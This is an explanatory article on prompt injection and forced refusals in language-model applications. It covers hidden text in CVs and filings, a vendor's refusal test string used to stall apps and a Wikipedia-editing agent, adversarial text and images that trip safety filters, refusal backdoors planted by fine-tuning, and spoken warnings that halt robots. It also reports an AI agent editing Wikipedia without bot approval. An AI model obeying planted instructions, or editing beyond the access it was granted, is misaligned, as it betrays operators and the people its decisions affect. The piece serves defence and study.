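# Forced refusals and manipulated decisions in language-model applications

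## How text in an application's input can change its decision

A language-model application is software that sends text to a language model, a program trained to continue text, and acts on the answer. Organisations use such applications to screen job applicants, mark essays, sort spam, summarise court filings and approve payments. Much of the input in these jobs is untrusted, meaning that someone other than the application's operator can write or alter it. Often that person stands to gain from the result. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in untrusted input and the model follows them instead of the operator's task. The application may then pass a candidate it should fail, or block a payment it should release. It may also return no decision, because the model refuses or halts on a request that the application should have served.

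### One sequence for instructions and data

The application assembles a new input for the model with each request. The operator's instructions usually come first, followed by the user's text, if there is a user, and then whatever the application has fetched for the task, such as an uploaded file, a web page, or database records. The software joins these pieces end to end, separated by tags that name the source of each. The model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

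*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes how the model then generates its output. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects a likely one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation on the longer sequence. It produces a "yes" to a screening question or a score of 82 out of 100 in this way. Every token already in the sequence can change the probabilities, regardless of who wrote it.

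Prompt injection is related to an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) see a similar flaw in language models, because data and instructions do not arrive through separate channels. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no way to make that separation because it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt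 injection may never have a complete fix of the same kind.

The source tags are the nearest thing to a boundary. Developers train models to give the operator's text more authority than the user's, and to treat fetched documents as material to work on. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of the tags. They built probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity and estimate which source the model has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags and 83% with no tags. The same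 passages still scored 85% when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, which shows that the style of the text outweighed its label.

Newer models' good test scores may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Ye and colleagues hid commands in a web page and asked agents, which are models that can operate software tools, to summarise it. A plain command to leak a secret file worked in 0–2% of attempts on OpenAI models from 2025, except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. When the page also contained fabricated reasoning in the model's own style, the rate rose to 56–70%. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not where text comes from. Those models are now at least a generation old, but in October 2026 the French technology site Clubic published *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Boero, 2026), which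 drew on interviews with five security experts and reported that even the best models cannot yet fend off prompt injection.

### The path of one submission

Suppose a recruiter's application scores each CV from 0 to 100 and invites everyone who reaches 70. It processes each CV as follows.

1. The applicant uploads a CV as a PDF. The applicant controls everything in this file, including parts that no viewer displays.
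2. Software extracts the text. An outsider has no access to this step, but white letters on a white page come out looking like all the others.
3. The application joins the recruiter's instruction to the extracted text. If it also fetches a reference or a portfolio page, then the referee, and anyone who can edit that page, writes into the sequence too.
4. The model produces a score, perhaps with a sentence of reasons.
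5. Software picks the number out of the answer, compares it with 70 and sends an invitation or a rejection.

The model's score and the software's comparison make up the decision layer, the part of an application where a model returns a choice, a yes or no, or a score that software then acts on. Outsiders can't write to this layer directly, but the score depends on everything in the model's input, and outsiders may have written most of that input.

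Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, used an algebra quiz to test the extraction step on its own. The printed page showed five problems, but one version of the PDF also contained a sixth that readers could not see and text-extraction software would pick up. Howard gave the quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for complete worked answers. Both noticed something odd about the document and still solved the sixth problem. This was a mild test, because the extra problem was harmless and neither assistant abandoned its original task. Even so, the hidden text gave the assistants a task that the person who supplied the page could not have seen on it.

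Because the decision depends on a threshold, a small change in the score can reverse it. An applicant whose CV would score 66 without the planted praise needs four more points, and a model that discounts most of the praise may still add them. The software keeps only the score, so its records don't show that the praise raised it. The invitation looks like any other unless somebody rereads the CV as the model received it.

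### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the application and types the instructions into it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in a document, web page or record that the model reads while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two by what the attacker can do. A direct attacker can submit requests (query access), while an indirect attacker can change material that the model will take in (resource control). The victim of an indirect attack is often the legitimate user.

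The CV case counts as indirect injection because the model is working for the recruiter, even though applicants submit the file themselves. David C also classifies it as indirect. A site where students paste in their own essays for marking is closer to direct injection. In practice, a list of everyone who can get text into the model's input is a better guide to an application's exposure than this distinction.

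*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. The term "prompt injection" was then only months old, and researchers had assumed that the person attacking a chatbot was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues attacked mock applications they had built on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, and a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. For the Bing tests, they put instructions in the comments of a web page's code, which a browser does not display, and opened the page beside the assistant. The instructions were to give false summaries, slant answers to a political side, or try to coax personal details out of the user, and the assistant complied. Prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them were not blocked when they came from the page. These were demonstrations on early products,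 without measured success rates, but they established that an attacker can manipulate an application without access to it, by planting text in something it will read. The paper lists several such routes, including pages that a search retrieves, emails that an assistant processes, text that a user copies from a website into a chat, and images.

The standard formalisation followed in October of that year. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, start from a target task, which consists of an instruction *s* and data *x*. The application joins them and returns the model's answer, *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where *f* is the model and ⊕ means "followed by". The attacker has a second task in mind, with its own instruction *s′* and data *x′*, and works both into the original data:

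*x̃* = *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)

Here *A* is the attacker's method of combining the pieces and *x̃* is the attacked data. The application does not detect the change and returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*). The attack succeeds if that answer accomplishes the second task instead of the first. In the paper's example, *s* is an instruction to answer yes or no to whether a CV shows three years' experience with PyTorch, a programming library, and *x* is the text of the CV. The injected instruction is to print the injected data, which is the word "yes".

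The attacker changes only the data, and does not need to know the operator's instruction or which model is used. Attacks differ in the choice of *A*. In 2023, even the simplest attack, which added the second task to the end of the data, worked well on GPT-4. Across 49 pairings of seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, it averaged 0.62 on a scale where 1 means that the model performed the injected task perfectly. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) applied the same formula to agents, where *x* can be the result that a software tool returns in the middle of a job.

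### A service that stops and a decision that is wrong

An attacker who can change a system's answer can attack its availability or its integrity, and the two call for different remedies. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as interference that disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. An integrity violation forces the system to perform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. Their taxonomy also covers the theft of private information and the misuse of a model for harmful ends. An attacker can use planted text to attack availability by ordering the model to do a time-consuming task before every answer, telling it that it may not use its search function, or garbling its output so that the next piece of software fails. A forced refusal, in which an attacker causes the model to decline or halt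 on a legitimate request, is also an availability attack, and it amounts to denial of service when it shuts out the people entitled to use the service.

The code that handles a model's output can turn a refusal into a wrong decision. Suppose planted text makes the recruiter's model decline to score a CV. If the software sends the file to a person, the recruiter loses some time. If it records the missing score as zero, the applicant is rejected and nobody notices the error. Software that lets unscored items through makes the opposite error, which would be worse in an application that approves payments.

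The people who benefit from changing a decision also differ, as do the places where they must put their text. An applicant who wants approval has the easiest task, because they fully control a document that the model is certain to read. Litigants have the same advantage, as do authors who hide text in manuscripts for peer reviewers' models. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer had been caught hiding prompt injections in court filings and had responded by hiding more. A year earlier, Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, had warned that a summarising tool takes in a brief's full text layer, so one party could give the court's software guidance that the judge never sees.

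A rival who wants someone else rejected has to get text into what the model reads about that person, through a review, a reference or a public web page. This is easy when an application ranks several CVs in a single request, because each applicant can write about the others in their own CV. Indirect injection can also make an assistant leave a chosen source out of its answer, so the rival may prefer to have the person omitted rather than criticised.

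A saboteur who wants to stop an application from serving anyone gains little by planting text in a single CV, because a refusal on that file harms only the person who sent it. The saboteur needs to plant text that the model will process repeatedly, such as an entry in a shared database or a page that many searches return. But any useless answer will do, so the saboteur needs much less precise control over the output than someone seeking a particular score.

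### Counting successes

Researchers measure the effect of planted text in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases that end in the outcome the attacker wanted. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when the planted text is added, and measuring it requires running every case with and without that text.

If an application accepts 10 of 100 submissions without injection and 73 with it, the attack success rate is 73%. But that figure includes submissions the application would have accepted anyway. Assuming all 10 of those stay accepted, the injection flipped 63 of the 90 rejections, or 70%. The two rates are close because the application accepted few submissions without injection. If it had accepted 70 without injection and 73 with it, the attack success rate would still be 73%, but the injection would have flipped only 3 of 30 rejections, or 10%.

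The denominator also needs checking. The same 63 changes give a rate of 63% when divided by all 100 submissions. For a rival who wants rejections, the relevant cases in the first example are the 10 acceptances, because the other 90 submissions would have been rejected anyway.

When the injected task was of the same type as the real one, Liu and colleagues could not always tell whether an attack had worked. If a model labels a harmless message "non-spam", it may have followed the injected instruction or simply classified the message correctly. They therefore attacked only messages that really were spam. This removes most of the ambiguity, but if a model sometimes misses spam anyway, a few of its ordinary mistakes will still be counted as successful attacks. Results can also vary by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Liu and colleagues fixed the random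 seed for the open models and set the randomness of the closed ones low. A study that does neither should also run the clean submissions twice to find out how many decisions change without an attack.

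## A test string that stopped applications built on Claude

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a fixed string of characters for developers to use in testing. Claude refused whenever a developer sent it. In January 2026 people showed that the string had the same effect in a web page or file that Claude was reading for somebody else, and by May Anthropic had patched the behaviour. In the months between, an outsider who could get one line of text into Claude's input could often force a refusal without having to persuade the model.

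### Why the string existed

Other companies' software sends text to Claude through an API, which can stream the answer back piece by piece as the model produces it. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic has run safety classifiers on these streams. They check for violations of its policies and can cut an answer off mid-sentence.

In September 2025, Anthropic told developers that after a refusal, their software would receive a response with no message for the user and a status field, the stop reason, set to "refusal". The application had to detect this status, supply its own message and remove the refused turn from the conversation before continuing.

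Code like this is hard to test because a developer would need to write a request bad enough to trigger the filters, and the same request might not trigger them the next day. Nick Frichette, a security researcher who documented the string's misuse in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, considers it a good testing tool because it let developers reliably check how their software handled a partial answer and a missing explanation.

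Frichette credits the original research on the test string's misuse to Austin Parker. By 22 January 2026, Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, had reported that Claude stopped when a user gave it a link to the Anthropic documentation page containing the string and asked what the page was. Moratti expected people to put the string into malicious programs to prevent analysis, and to use it against scrapers that pass web pages to Claude.

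### From one refusal to a lasting outage

Suppose a company uses Claude to sort support tickets, and a customer pastes the string into a ticket. When the software sends the ticket to Claude, the response ends with the refusal status, and the ticket stays unsorted. The string could also arrive in a web page that an agent fetches, a log that a software tool returns, a document from a database or a message in a shared chat.

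So far the company has lost one ticket. The damage is greater if the application holds conversations. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the application has to store the conversation and send it again with each new message. If the third message contains the string, every later request also contains it and fails, however innocent the new message is, until somebody deletes the third message or clears the history. Frichette calls such a refusal "sticky". Where several people share a chat, one of them can stop Claude for everybody, and restarting the software doesn't help if it reloads the saved conversation.

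A refusal can also be mistaken for a finished job. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Lukasz Olejnik considers an automated audit that accepts source code or a design document and asks the model which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the response ends before the model has chosen any checks, and the record of the run can look like a normal completion. Someone could then get bad code through the audit without persuading the model to approve it. Frichette suggests that a customer of a shared service could also trigger refusals in their own sessions so that a compliance bot never examines them. Both scenarios are plausible given how such software is built, but neither author reports a real case.

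The string was not an instruction, and it stopped applications without Claude having to obey it, so training a model to disregard commands in fetched documents would probably have given no protection.

### Site owners who blocked Claude

The blogger Aphyr, annoyed by spam written with language models, added the string to every page of his site in January 2026. When he asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that the model's safety filters had flagged it. He also found that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so a newly added string could take days to have any effect. In his tests, the string worked only where the page formatted it as computer code, and Claude seemed to ignore it in ordinary paragraphs. One of his readers had tried it on other websites without that formatting and seen no effect.

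On 13 February cerement (2026), in *of agents and refusals*, also put the string on a page but had doubts about adding it to software projects. The obvious place was a file of instructions for Claude, but such a file might suggest that the project's author welcomed AI tools. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, another person reported putting the string in a public code repository without knowing whether it was useful.

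These posts show that people deployed the string, but only Aphyr reported a test in which it blocked Claude from the author's own site. Nobody measured how much unwanted traffic it prevented. It could not stop a crawler from copying a page, because Claude refused only when it read the copy. It also blocked people who wanted a summary, as well as spammers.

Frichette also lists one piece of malware as an instance of the technique in the wild, as Moratti had predicted.

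### The agent that stopped on its own talk page

The best-documented outage involved a Claude-based AI agent that began editing Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist in the first week of March 2026, without approval to operate as a bot. After volunteers recognised its writing as machine-generated, an editor posted the string on the account's talk page, where Wikipedia editors leave each other messages.

The agent, TomWikiAssist, later reported in *The Refusal String Attack* that its software fetched the talk page on a schedule and that every run that did so stopped at that point. The logs showed only usage policy violations, not an error, which made it look as though the agent had done something wrong. Its operator first removed Wikipedia from the agent's goals, but the runs kept failing, presumably because the stored context from earlier runs already contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve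 hours of debugging. The operator then cleared the stored context and added code to replace the string before it could reach the model.

A language model's account of its own failure is weak evidence by itself, and this agent's posts do not quite agree with each other. In *The Interrogation*, posted on 12 March, TomWikiAssist (2026) stated that an editor had posted the string twice without affecting the agent's responses. *TomWikiAssist*, an outside account on The Wikipedian, a blog about the encyclopedia, resolves most of the contradiction. The agent stopped responding after the first posting. When the string appeared again several days later, the agent kept responding and filed a complaint about the editor's conduct. The editor then searched the software's public history and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

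The silence alone is weak evidence, because another editor blocked the account soon afterwards. The code change is better evidence, because it fits the agent's description of the repair. The presumed operator had not replied to the blog by the time of publication. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) also describes the case, but its account of the string comes from the agent's posts, so it adds no independent confirmation. The agent is the only source for the twelve hours and the failed first repair.

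### The antivirus comparison

Several people, including the Wikipedia agent, compared the string to the EICAR test file, which antivirus programs flag by agreement so that users can check that their scanner works. Like Claude's string, the EICAR file is public and does no damage of its own.

Claude's test string could disrupt more than EICAR's. EICAR's specification limits detection to a file that begins with the test string and contains nothing after it except blank space, so quoting the string in a manual should not make a scanner flag the manual. Claude's string worked inside longer texts, as Moratti found when Anthropic's own manual triggered a refusal. A scanner also normally reports what it found and goes on to the next file, whereas Claude's refusal came without a reason and could block the rest of the conversation.

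A commenter on Hacker News suggested a closer comparison, the text that administrators put in the body of an email to test a spam filter. That text does work inside a longer message, but the filter blocks only the message that contains it and still delivers the next one.

### Whose fault it was

Frichette calls the string an integration risk, not a vulnerability in Claude. Such a risk arises when an application gives the model untrusted input without safeguards. His view has good support. Anthropic had told developers to check for the refusal status and reset the conversation, and had warned that refusals would otherwise continue. An application that followed those instructions would have lost one request, not a whole conversation. Developers needed the same code for genuine refusals anyway, because the filters could stop an answer at any time. Olejnik points out that other text can also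 trigger refusals, though less predictably.

Even if an application detected the refusal and reset itself perfectly, it could not complete the request that contained the string. An auditing tool, for example, would still have failed to audit the document. The only complete defence within an application was to remove the string from every input, which developers could do only if they knew it existed. Anthropic had presented the string as something to send as a prompt, and the September 2025 page did not warn that it would work equally well inside text written by a stranger.

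Anthropic could have fixed the problem for every application at once. A commenter on Tildes, a discussion site, proposed that Claude react to the string only in a prompt and ignore it in the results of software tools. This would have protected the Wikipedia agent if its software passed on the page as a tool result, but not the ticket sorter, whose software pastes the customer's words into the prompt. A test setting outside the text, such as a request option that only the developer's software can set, would have protected both because outsiders could not trigger the refusal by planting text.

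Persistent failures and misread audits were faults in the applications, but the trigger itself was a design fault. The strongest reason for thinking so is that its predictability was as useful to an attacker as to developers. The same Hacker News discussion, from around the start of May 2026, began with a similar problem. A user found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, disconnected and used up the session's allowance when a project's history contained a line naming OpenClaw, a separate agent program. One person reproduced part of this and others could not, so the cause remains uncertain. Still, commenters immediately saw that projects hostile to AI could plant such a line on purpose.

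### Handling a refusal

One documented remedy is a filter that looks for the string in user input, fetched pages and tool results, and replaces it before the application assembles the prompt. The Wikipedia agent submitted such a filter to NanoClaw, the program it ran on. Clawdbot, another agent program, apparently had one too, although the evidence is a session log on Traces in which an AI describes the code. A filter is easy to run and reliably catches a known string, but it can't catch text that nobody has listed. The Wikipedia agent's post also describes a way to limit the damage without recognising the string. The application fetches pages in a separate process, so a failure there doesn't affect the main one.

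The application should check the stop reason before it uses anything else in the response. If the stop reason is "refusal", the application has to remove some or all of the conversation before it tries again. Deleting only the refused turn keeps the rest of the history, but in a long agent run it may be hard to tell which page or log contained the trigger. Clearing the whole conversation is safer but loses the work done so far.

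Frichette suggests that after a refusal, the application still complete the job by serving a stored answer, applying a fixed rule or passing the case to a person. For audits, Olejnik recommends recording the result as "assessment incomplete" and trying another route. Olejnik also recommends keeping items separate so that one refusal cannot suppress a whole batch.

### What the patch left in place

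Three pieces of evidence indicate roughly when the fix was made, though none gives the exact day. A Hacker News user reported in the same discussion that Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the string and could repeat it. By the middle of May, Anthropic had removed the string from *Streaming refusals*, its documentation page for developers. Frichette marked the technique as deprecated and noted that Anthropic had patched it as of May.

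Refusals still came without a reason in mid-May. In June, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged API requests would return a reason, after critics objected to hidden restrictions on using its Fable 5 model for AI development. By November, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* described responses that name a policy category and include a short explanation. These details would have shortened the Wikipedia agent's twelve hours of debugging, although the category and explanation can both be empty.

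The other weaknesses remained in November. An application that resends a refused conversation is refused again. A refusal arrives with the code for a successful request, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. In batch jobs, where software submits many requests together, the API marks a refused item as "succeeded", and a program that relies on that label will record an unread document as finished.

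Anthropic now advises developers to retry on a different Claude model, because the one that refused will usually refuse again. The API can do this automatically, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists several gaps. The automatic retry does not cover batches, or calls that an agent's tools make to other models. If the second model has reached its usage limit, the application receives the original refusal. Once a conversation has moved to the second model, the API can keep it there for about an hour. That model may be less capable, depending on the policy category, so someone who plants the right text could still cause a weaker model to make the decision.

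Text can trigger a refusal without containing a secret code. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning can set off its filters. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes malware that carried text on forbidden subjects, apparently to make AI scanners refuse to read further.

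## Harmless requests blocked by triggered safety filters

Anthropic designed Claude's test string to force refusals. An attacker without such a string can exploit the mistakes of a safety filter, which blocks requests judged harmful. The filter can be a classifier or the model's own training. Most research on attacking filters concerns jailbreaks, which get harmful requests past them. Since 2024, a few researchers have studied the reverse attack, which makes a filter block harmless requests.

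### Two kinds of mistake

In effect, a filter scores how harmful each request looks and blocks those whose scores reach a threshold. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, partly because people with different purposes ask for the same things. A vaccine researcher and someone planning a biological attack may both want to know how to grow a pathogen. The filter therefore blocks some harmless requests (false positives) and lets through some harmful ones (false negatives).

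Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. With a high threshold, the filter might block 80 of them, along with 50 harmless requests. With a lower threshold, it might block 95 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The lower threshold stops 15 more harmful requests but adds 450 false positives. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake, but moving the threshold of any given classifier reduces one kind and increases the other.

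An attacker can exploit a safety filter's false positives by adding text that raises the score of a harmless request. If the request alone scores 0.2 and the threshold is 0.7, the added text has to raise the score by 0.5. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.4 to catch more misuse, an increase of 0.2 is enough.

Models that refuse without a separate classifier make similar mistakes. Developers train them on harmful requests paired with refusals, but those requests also contain harmless wording. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the model learns to associate that wording with refusing too, and later refuses harmless requests that share it.

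### False refusals without an attacker

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's own products send blocked requests to a weaker Claude model, so the user may still get an answer.

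At launch, Anthropic stated that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This figure is an upper limit on false positives because it also includes correctly caught misuse. A session can contain many requests, so the share of individual requests affected was probably lower. The figure predates a classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A spokesperson had already warned Fortune that users might see more false positives as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

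False positives fall unevenly across users, which an average over all sessions doesn't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the launch classifiers blocked almost every biology query. A biologist could therefore meet refusals constantly while most other users hardly noticed them.

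Fable 5 was also unusually strict (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*), so the 5% ceiling is a poor guide to other companies' models. It does show that an operator who occasionally sees a harmless request refused has little reason to suspect an attack.

### Text that turns harmless requests into refusals

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) measured how far an attacker could raise the false positive rate. The preprint appeared in 2024 and the published version in October 2025.

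In the main scenario, the attacker changes the user's prompt template, a saved text of standing instructions that many client programs attach to whatever the user types before sending both to the server. The attacker does this either through a software flaw that allows writing to the user's files or by persuading the user to adopt a template from a malicious source. Every later request then carries the attacker's text. The attacker has no access to the server, but the server's filter reads the attacker's text and the user's question together.

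Zhang and colleagues write the filter as a function *f* that returns 1 for an unsafe request and 0 for a safe one. The user's text is *m*ᵤ and the template is *m*ₜ. The attacker wants to find a changed template, *g*(*m*ₜ), such that

*f*(*m*ᵤ ⊕ *m*ₜ) = 0 but *f*(*m*ᵤ ⊕ *g*(*m*ₜ)) = 1

for every harmless *m*ᵤ. A single piece of text has to work on questions that the attacker has never seen.

To find such text, the researchers started with openly harmful requests and used software to alter and shorten them, keeping versions that still triggered the filter but no longer resembled the original. The results were short jumbles of words with no clear meaning. Jumbles made only of English words averaged 30 characters and caused Llama Guard 3, a publicly downloadable filter that Meta released in 2024, to block 97.4% of harmless requests. Banning a list of toxic words raised the average length to 49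 characters, but the filter still blocked 97.6% of harmless requests. A person reading the template might well notice an odd phrase but would not find an obviously dangerous instruction.

The requests covered general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of requests that each filter blocked when the attacker could use any characters and had full access to the filter's weights. Llama Guard and its successors are separate classifiers, while Vicuna 1.5 is a 2023 chat model whose refusals come from its own training.

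| Filter | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |

The attack worked best on short requests, in which the added text makes up more of the filter's input. Each version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the one before. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had neglected attacks that cause false positives.

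An attacker who could only send queries and read the answers did worse. With text at the end, this version of the attack blocked 85.1% of requests on Llama Guard 3, 52.7% on GPT-3.5 and 15.5% on GPT-4o. Text built for Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rates were lower because it reasons before answering, but that explanation is doubtful, since GPT-4o is not one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The highest rates apply to operators whose filter the attacker can download and study.

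The weakest part of the scenario is the assumption that the attacker can already rewrite files on the user's computer. Someone with that access can usually do more harm than causing refusals. Zhang and colleagues answer that this attack is stealthier than shutting the program down, for example, and the user may indeed blame the service. They tested the attack on a maths assistant in AnythingLLM, a program for building language-model applications, with a server that ran Llama 3 behind Llama Guard 3, and almost every request failed. Public records listed 46 security flaws in AnythingLLM, most of them involving improper file access, but they report no real attack of this kind.

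Some applications are easier to attack. If an agent adds a file's contents to the model's input, the attacker needs to control only that file. A document fetched from a database could serve the same purpose. The attacker would then have less control over where the text ends up, so the last column of the table is more relevant.

### Poisoned training examples

In a second form of the attack, the attacker corrupts the model instead of the request. Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and an attacker may be able to slip examples into that data or offer a tainted dataset for download. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on ten harmless requests, each followed by a refusal. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of new harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 2.3%.

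They then added a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The 20 training examples for this version included harmless requests with normal answers, and similar requests with the trigger and a refusal. With the trigger in the template, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The trigger was an ordinary, polite sentence of a kind many templates contain, so nobody reading the template would have reason to remove it. But the attacker needs access to both the training data and the prompt, which makes the backdoor harder to use in practice.

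### Defences that weakened the filter

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against the added text. One makes random changes to a request before the filter reads it, to try to disrupt attack text that depends on exact wording. The other adds the defender's own text, optimised to counteract the attacker's. The defences could reduce the attack's success rate to around 40%, but even when nobody was attacking, the defended filter caught less than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. An operator would have been better off with the unprotected filter unless attacks were very common.

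The paper's remaining advice is to protect the client software and, when many requests fail, to inspect by hand what the application sends. Inspection would work for a template, because a person can compare the saved file with the original. It is harder when the text arrives in a different document each time.

### Newer filters

Later filters that process images as well as text have the same weakness. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made small changes to photographs of everyday scenes so that a filter would classify them as unsafe. In their scenario, the attacker posts the pictures publicly, people download them, and an image editor or chatbot then rejects those people's requests. The attacker therefore needs no access to anyone's computer.

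Researchers tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard 1.2, Qwen-Guard 1.2 and ShieldVLM on 100 images from each of two collections. Each image came with ten realistic requests that the attack software had not used. Each filter blocked at most 0.4% of the requests with the original images, but between 75.6% and 85.9% when the software could shift each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255. Most of the effect survived routine image processing. In a test with smaller changes on Llama Guard 3 Vision, JPEG compression reduced the blocked share from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%.

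An attacker needs access to the targeted filter's weights to achieve these rates. Images prepared for one filter triggered the others in only 0.7–3.7% of cases. Shi and colleagues argue that this would help a company disrupt a competitor's service without affecting its own. The low transfer rate also protects services whose filters are secret, at least from this method. Neither this study nor the one by Zhang and colleagues tested the classifiers on Fable 5 or any other model of its generation.

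### Spoken warnings that stopped a robot

A model that controls a robot has to act on warnings, and an attacker can exploit this without studying the model's weights. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, April 2026) simulated a household robot whose microphone feeds a speech-to-text program. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, receives the transcript and chooses the robot's next action. An attacker could insert words into the transcript by hiding a cheap loudspeaker nearby or compromising the transcription service.

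At each decision, the model received a computer-generated photograph of a home, the transcript, the conversation so far and a task such as fetching a baby's bottle. It chose from about 25 actions, including moving, picking something up, stopping, alerting a human and acknowledging an instruction. Steinberg and Gal inserted 15 phrases, each of roughly one to five tokens. Some were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and others reported hazards such as smoke, a spill or an overheating motor. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

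The researchers counted hard stops separately from disruptions of any kind, which also included false alerts to a human and turns spent acknowledging the warning instead of doing the task. They tested seven system prompts, which are the operator's standing instructions to the model. The paper describes all seven as defences, although the first is an ordinary prompt that treats audio as trustworthy. The table averages the results of the four models for the five most effective phrases.

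| Instruction in the system prompt | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 31% | 50% |
| Slow down and ask the operator, but do not stop on audio alone | 24% | 53% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore commands and warnings from audio | 12% | 41% |
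| Wait for three consistent signals within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

The voice rule did little because the model could not recognise a voice from a written transcript. The other rules prevented many hard stops but replaced some of them with other disruptions. With the instruction to ignore audio, Qwen3-VL made a hard stop in 10% of attacked cases and acknowledged the warning in another 88%. It would reply that it had noted the alert and would carry on as instructed, which used up the turn in which it should have acted. Gemini 3 Flash never stopped under the rule requiring three signals, yet 39% of its responses were still disruptive, mostly through acknowledgements and false alerts. Operators may overlook these interruptions because the robot doesn't freeze, and people who receive repeated false alerts may start ignoring them.

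Steinberg and Gal conclude that the defences change the form of disruption without removing it. Their figures only partly support this. Qwen3-VL often gave acknowledgements without any attack, and under the instruction to ignore audio, the attack raised its disruption rate by only 31.5 percentage points, to 98%. The same instruction cut Gemini's disruption rate from 77% to 5%, and the three-signal rule cut GPT-5 Nano's from 70% to 5%. In those two cases, no other form of disruption replaced the hard stops.

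The results were less encouraging in longer conversations. Steinberg and Gal repeated the attack over four turns and let each model see its earlier answers. When instructed to ignore audio, Gemini made no hard stops and GPT-5 Nano made them in 1.7% of attacked turns, but their disruption rates were 31% and 34%. A defence that appears to work on a single decision may therefore fail during a longer task.

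Different phrases also helped the attacker more than repeated ones. Two different warnings stopped InternVL3.5 in 65.8% of cases, against 35.8% for the same warning given twice. For Qwen3-VL the rates were 90.0% and 45.8%, while Gemini showed almost no difference until the attacker added a third phrase. Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. Here one attacker supplied all the warnings, so they were not independent, as warnings from separate sensors could be.

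### Real alarms and false ones

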